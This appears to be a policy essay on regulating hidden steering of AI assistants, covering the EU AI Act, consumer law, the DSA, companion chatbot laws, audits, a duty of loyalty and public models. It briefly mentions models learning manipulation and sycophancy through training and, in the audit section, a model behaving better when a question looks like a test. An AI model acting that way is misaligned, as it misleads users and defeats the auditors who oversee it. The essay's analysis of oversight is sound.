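The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
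3. The techniques have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments published in July 2026 left the ban in place and added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December, as the law firm Abreu Advogados explains in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

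The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The guidelines mention models that learn manipulative techniques because people rate the resulting answers highly during training, which is also how sycophancy arises. Another example is a companion app that puts users at risk of suicide by making them emotionally dependent.

The main weakness is the fourth condition. Suppose a hidden commission leads 10 million people to pay £40 too much each for a washing machine, a total loss of £400 million. The guidelines count the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case, and a £40 loss may not qualify. Political influence is even harder to fit under this condition. If an assistant misleads Ruth about a rail strike and she votes differently, she has suffered none of the main types of harm the guidelines describe,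 which are physical, psychological and financial.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the ban's threshold high and some of its elements very subjective. The European Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because the fines are large.

### Consumer law and advertising

EU consumer law has a lower threshold. A commercial practice can be unlawful if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision she would not otherwise have made, and nobody has to prove that she lost much. The EU's highest court has also held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. That ruling matters because the models in the book experiment promoted some titles largely by describing others blandly, without saying anything false.

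Traders are responsible for what their chatbots tell consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2*. EU law also forbids companies that provide search results from hiding that someone paid for a higher ranking. If a court treated an AI assistant's shortlist of products as search results, a manufacturer's secret payment to appear on it would already be illegal.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the main directive in this area with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The existing ban covers only online platforms. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the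 member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

The proposal also covers AI agents that act on people's behalf. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well from these agents. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new prohibitions but objects that users would still have to do too much of the work themselves.

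Consumer law covers commercial practices, so it doesn't apply when an AI company's owner slants answers about an election, because the owner isn't selling anything. DSA Observatory (2026) recommends widening the definition of commercial practices to include all the influences and designs that people encounter online. That would close the gap, but it would also give consumer authorities some power over political speech.

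Enforcement is the other difficulty. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* blames the failure of existing rules on slow and overly complicated procedures. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) argues that advertising gives AI companies the same incentives that damaged social media, but that the results will be much harder for users and regulators to detect. Labels alone are a weak remedy, as the book experiment showed. A law banning payment for influence over the answer itself would do more, and would turn OpenAI's present promise into a duty for every company.

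### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental wellbeing.

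*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists what else designation requires: independent audits, a public archive of ads, and access to data for approved researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources. A researcher could therefore ask for data showing which newspapers never appear in its answers about a strike, because users can't see this for themselves.

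It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The designation is based on 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission or the courts disagree, the rules could cover an answer about a rail strike if ChatGPT searched for it, but not if the model answered from its training. The law firm Hogan Lovells sees similar uncertainty about which EU digital laws cover chatbots, virtual assistants and agents.

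### Rules on dependence

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. As enacted, both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours | If a reasonable person might think it was human |
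| Reminders to take a break | None | Every three hours, for users the company knows are under 18 |
| Who can enforce it | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Anyone the violation injures, for at least $1,000 per violation |

These laws deal mainly with emergencies and with people who mistake a chatbot for a human. Most of the dependence that researchers have found involves neither. People respond socially to AI even when they know what it is, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, so a reminder that it isn't human may change little. Someone who talks to a companion for two and three-quarter hours every night, or more than 19 hours a week, would never reach the three-hour mark. An earlier draft of California's law would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other means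 of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that provision.

General assistants also fit the legal definitions awkwardly. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, which ChatGPT arguably can. New York's covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship, including by asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, so it would exclude many assistants.

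Addictive design has only just entered the EU debate as a legal category. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term appears for the first time in the operative parts of two proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act on children's safety online. Sibony and colleagues point out that the Digital Fairness Act would state that continuing to use a service is a consumer decision. A chatbot that used guilt to keep people talking could then break consumer law even if those people bought nothing.

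The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has mostly gathered information so far. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it was separately investigating whether OpenAI and Anthropic had broken consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

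The FTC's existing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices could cover hidden steering. Breaking a public promise can count as deception, so the FTC could pursue OpenAI if advertisers turned out to influence ChatGPT's answers. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can also be substantial enough to make a practice unfair, so the £40 overcharge that the EU's AI Act would probably miss could qualify. In either case, the FTC would first have to discover the steering.

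### Keeping rivals within reach

Competition authorities can stop the market from becoming more concentrated by blocking mergers. Under the US merger guidelines, authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the concentration index in a market that is already highly concentrated. Combining two companies adds twice the product of their market shares. If OpenAI, with 46.4 per cent of assistant users in May 2026, bought a rival with only 2 per cent, the index would rise by

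2 × 46.4 × 2 = 186 points.

The leading AI company could hardly buy a significant competitor without a challenge under merger law. But merger law does nothing about companies that grow by attracting users, and AI companies have often preferred partnerships and mass hiring to takeovers. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

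Courts and regulators can also limit default placement. In September 2025 a US federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and later limited default contracts to one year. Google can still pay for placement, and both sides appealed. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to let people change their defaults easily. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually become a gatekeeper service under the Act's search engine category. OpenAI would then also have to stop favouring its own products in search rankings. But Copilot lost most of its daily app users despite Microsoft's dominance on personal computers, so removing a default may matter less than making it easy for people to switch assistants.

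The law gives people only part of what they need to switch from one AI assistant to another. Under EU data protection law, Ruth has a right to receive the information she has provided to a company in a form that another company's software can read, and to have it sent there directly where this is technically feasible. This covers her messages, but probably not the conclusions the assistant drew from them, such as that she worries about money or gives way in arguments. Those conclusions may be what makes the assistant useful to her. A better right would include them, which would also let Ruth correct any that were wrong.

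Moving a memory to a new company also creates a privacy problem. That company receives years of confidences at once, including what Ruth said about her sister, who never agreed to this. Ruth should be able to choose which notes to move, and the old company should have to delete its copy if she asks.

### How to audit for hidden steering

Ruth will want to switch only if she learns that something is wrong, so someone must be able to detect a slant. An auditor would need four kinds of evidence to do that.

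The auditor would start with the owner's instructions: every system prompt in use, the written principles and rater guidance used in post-training, and the rules for ranking web sources. These show what the owner intended. The auditor would also need the owner's advertising contracts and a list of its political and commercial interests to decide what to examine most closely.

A log of changes would show who altered what, when, and with whose approval. After someone changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, the public had only xAI's account of what had happened. An owner could still delete an embarrassing entry from the log. The standard way to detect this is to include in each entry a short code that a program calculates from the entry before it. If the auditor keeps the latest code, the codes will no longer match when someone removes or rewrites an earlier entry.

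Test questions would show what the assistant actually does. The auditor would ask the same ones many times before and after each change. Asking many different questions creates a further problem. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, an auditor who tests 1,000 questions should expect about 50 false alarms even if nothing has changed. To keep the risk at 5 per cent for the whole set, the auditor can allow only 0.005 per cent for each question. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in recommendations of one brand then takes

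(4.06 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 4,780

answers before the change and as many after it, about three times what a single question would need. For 1,000 questions, that makes about 9.6 million answers. If each uses 100 tokens of input and 300 of output, at $1 and $5 per million, the whole test costs about $15,000. Web searches and human checking would add to this, but a consumer group or a university could still afford it.

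The harder problem is making sure the tests reflect what users see. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and ran the engine more cleanly. A model could likewise behave better when a question looks like an audit. The auditor should take questions from real conversations, with users' permission, and send them through ordinary accounts at unpredictable times.

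Outside auditors most need an AI company's help when comparing how its system answers different users. On their own, they can create pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as income or politics, and compare the answers, but invented accounts lack years of memory. With users' permission, the company could instead run the auditor's questions in temporary copies of real accounts and hand over only the answers, with names removed. If people with money worries received more suggestions to borrow, the auditor would see it without reading anyone's conversations.

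The Digital Services Act will provide some of this for ChatGPT from January 2027. But the company chooses and pays the firm that audits it each year, and researchers without special approval will have a right only to data that anyone can see on the service, which excludes private answers. The Centre for Future Generations argues that lawmakers should require access for independent researchers from the start. It says social media companies have defended themselves in court by pointing to inconclusive research while withholding the data that could have settled the question.

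An audit can show that answers changed after the owner changed an instruction, but because people disagree about what neutral means, it can't show that the original answers were neutral.

### A duty of loyalty

Ruth can rely on her doctor without checking his work partly because the law makes him a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests before his own in a particular matter. Fiduciaries must keep confidences and avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. Doctors and lawyers must also act competently. Radsch (2026) observes in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that AI agents and chatbots owe their users no fiduciary duty.

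The duty would fall on the owner, since a model can't pay damages. If Ruth asked for a washing machine, the owner could not take a secret commission. If she asked about her sister, the owner could not use her distress to keep her talking or to sell her something. It could still earn money from her openly, as lawyers do by charging fees.

A duty of loyalty would also make small harms worth pursuing. In English law, an agent who takes a secret commission must hand it over to the client, even if the client lost nothing. Under the same rule, an AI company that took a secret £20 commission on each of 500,000 washing machines would owe £10 million, and no buyer would have to prove that a better machine existed. Individuals would rarely sue over £20, so the law would need to let regulators or consumer groups act for all the buyers.

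Courts are unlikely to create this duty of loyalty by themselves. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans did not owe it to their customers, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own commercial interests. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that sells subscriptions and ads. Lawmakers would have to impose the duty, and as of December 2026 no major jurisdiction has done so for general-purpose AI assistants.

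The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed something similar for online companies in 2016. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already have to serve shareholders, and can't be equally loyal to users whose attention they sell. This is a good objection to a vague duty added to an advertising business, but a weaker one to a statute that ranks the duties. Private hospitals also have shareholders, and their doctors still owe loyalty to patients.

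A duty of loyalty gives less guidance when a question concerns belief. A loyal adviser clearly wouldn't take money from a washing-machine maker, but it is much less clear how one would answer a question about a rail strike. A company might even defend flattery as loyalty because its users prefer it. The duty would work best for purchases, money and personal data, and for agents that act without showing their users the alternatives.

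### Publicly funded assistants

A state can fund an alternative to privately owned AI models instead of regulating their owners. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model, Apertus. Its developers published the model, the code and a full account of the training data, so outsiders can look for the source of any slant in its answers. The model is free to download. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses, and anyone can chat with it on the nonprofit website Public AI.

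Training such a model is cheap by the standards of the industry. The team's technical report describes a system of 4,096 chips that could do the work in about 90 days, or some 8.8 million chip-hours. If a chip rented for $2 an hour, that would come to about $18 million, without salaries or failed attempts. Running a popular assistant costs more. At $0.0065 a message, the earlier estimate for long conversations with one of OpenAI's cheaper models, a million people who each sent ten messages a day would cost

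1,000,000 × 10 × 365 × $0.0065 ≈ $24 million a year.

Few people have used Apertus as an everyday assistant. People tend to choose the best free product they know about, and the larger of Apertus's two original versions performed about as well as open models released a year earlier. A public project can't easily match the leading companies' spending.

A public AI model could be useful even if few people used it. Auditors could inspect how it was trained and compare its answers with those of private assistants. It would also mean that some people outside the AI companies knew how to build a model, and schools and libraries would have something to use if a private assistant's owner became untrustworthy.

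### A right to cognitive liberty

Some writers want to protect the mind more directly. Nita Farahany, a law professor, defines cognitive liberty as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Radsch includes in it the rights to form opinions without interference, keep one's thoughts private, and be protected from cognitive manipulation.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in force since 1976, protects freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions without interference, and states may not restrict either. But human rights treaties directly bind only governments, so a citizen manipulated by a company would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her. Newer laws mostly concern brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and its Supreme Court later ordered a company to delete data from a former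 senator's headset. These laws don't cover conversations with an AI assistant, which may reveal far more about a person's thinking than a headset does.

The main weakness of the proposed right is its unclear scope. Teachers, preachers and friends all interfere with people's opinions in some sense. A court would need a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, but researchers who tried to label manipulative replies from their text alone agreed with each other only moderately. The right would probably be most useful as a principle that helps courts interpret narrower laws, such as a ban on secret commissions.

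### The bills before Congress

Members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

These powers suit catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, much better than influence over belief. A slightly slanted assistant isn't dangerous in that sense, and a test before release can't detect a system prompt that the owner changes a month later. One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. But when an owner steers a model, the effect is intended and falls mainly on the company's own users. The same draft would place government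 evaluators inside AI companies. They could in principle check change logs as well, though it is unclear whether anyone would want government employees to do that.

### Could a state impose its own slant?

A government with the power to correct bias in AI assistants can also decide what counts as bias. China already does this openly, and the US government has begun to set conditions on the models it buys. Radsch, who wants much stronger regulation, also asks whether an American president could make the same demands of AI companies that he has made of universities and museums. President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, so an agency's formal independence may not last.

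This objection is decisive against some of the options and weak against others, depending on what a hostile government could do with each power. A regulator that enforces balance can punish a company because its assistant gave an accurate answer about the regulator's own party. A regulator that enforces disclosure of payments can harass a company, but can't easily use the rule to change what the assistant tells people about an election.

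| Option | Status in December 2026 | Effect on power over answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring neutral or correct answers | US federal purchasing only | Moves it to the state |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | In force in the EU | Moves a little to regulators and courts |
| Companion chatbot rules | In force in New York and California | Hardly changes it |
| Duty of loyalty | Not law for general assistants | Gives users and courts a check on it |
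| Easier switching | Partly in force in the EU | Spreads it among users and rivals |
| Outside audits | From January 2027 for ChatGPT in the EU | Spreads it, if several bodies have access |
| Public model | Apertus, since 2025 | Adds a supplier, or moves it if ministers control the model |
| Cognitive liberty | A proposal, with some older rights behind it | Moves some to courts |

This makes the threshold of significant harm in the EU's ban seem more reasonable. Although the threshold permits most steering by owners, it also prevents officials from treating every persuasive answer they dislike as manipulation.

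The details of a rule matter as much as its type. If a single government office audits every assistant, whoever runs that office gains a great deal of influence. Giving access to universities, newspapers and consumer groups in several countries lets the others easily expose a false accusation by one of them. Auditors should publish their findings and leave the decision to users or courts, with no power to rewrite answers themselves. A public model needs funding fixed for years ahead and a board that ministers can't dismiss, as good public broadcasters have. Because the Apertus team publishes its methods, outsiders have some chance of catching a minister who interferes.

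American law already limits the most dangerous option, which is letting the government decide what balance of views assistants should present. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that the government may not interfere with private speech merely to achieve what it considers a better balance. But courts haven't settled whether an assistant's answers count as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was protected.

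Leaving everything to the companies doesn't keep the state out, because a government can pressure a few owners in private, and users would have no way of knowing. A log that outside auditors can read would make such pressure harder to hide.

### What can't wait

Some measures lose most of their value if they start late. Logs and repeated tests are the clearest example, because nobody can go back and record how an assistant answered in 2026. Without that record, an auditor in 2030 could show that an assistant favors one side, but not that its owner had shifted its answers in that direction.

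Lawmakers should also act early to give people the right to move what an AI system remembers about them to another company, before they have built up ten years of data with one provider. They should be as early in banning secret commissions for AI agents that shop, since users seldom see the alternatives. Regulators have to stop harmful mergers when they are proposed, since courts rarely break up companies afterwards.

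Other measures can wait for better evidence. Researchers don't yet know which designs make adults dependent on ordinary assistants, so detailed limits on design would be guesses. A broad right to cognitive liberty will take years of argument to establish in any case. Governments could also postpone a public assistant for everyone, as long as they keep a team able to build one.

Even the urgent measures could take years. If the European Parliament and governments took two years to agree on the Digital Fairness Act, its rules would apply only from late 2029, because companies would have another 12 months to comply. Until then, European authorities would have to rely on existing laws. They could start by asking OpenAI to explain in its first risk assessment how it would detect a slant in ChatGPT's answers and who outside the company could check for it.
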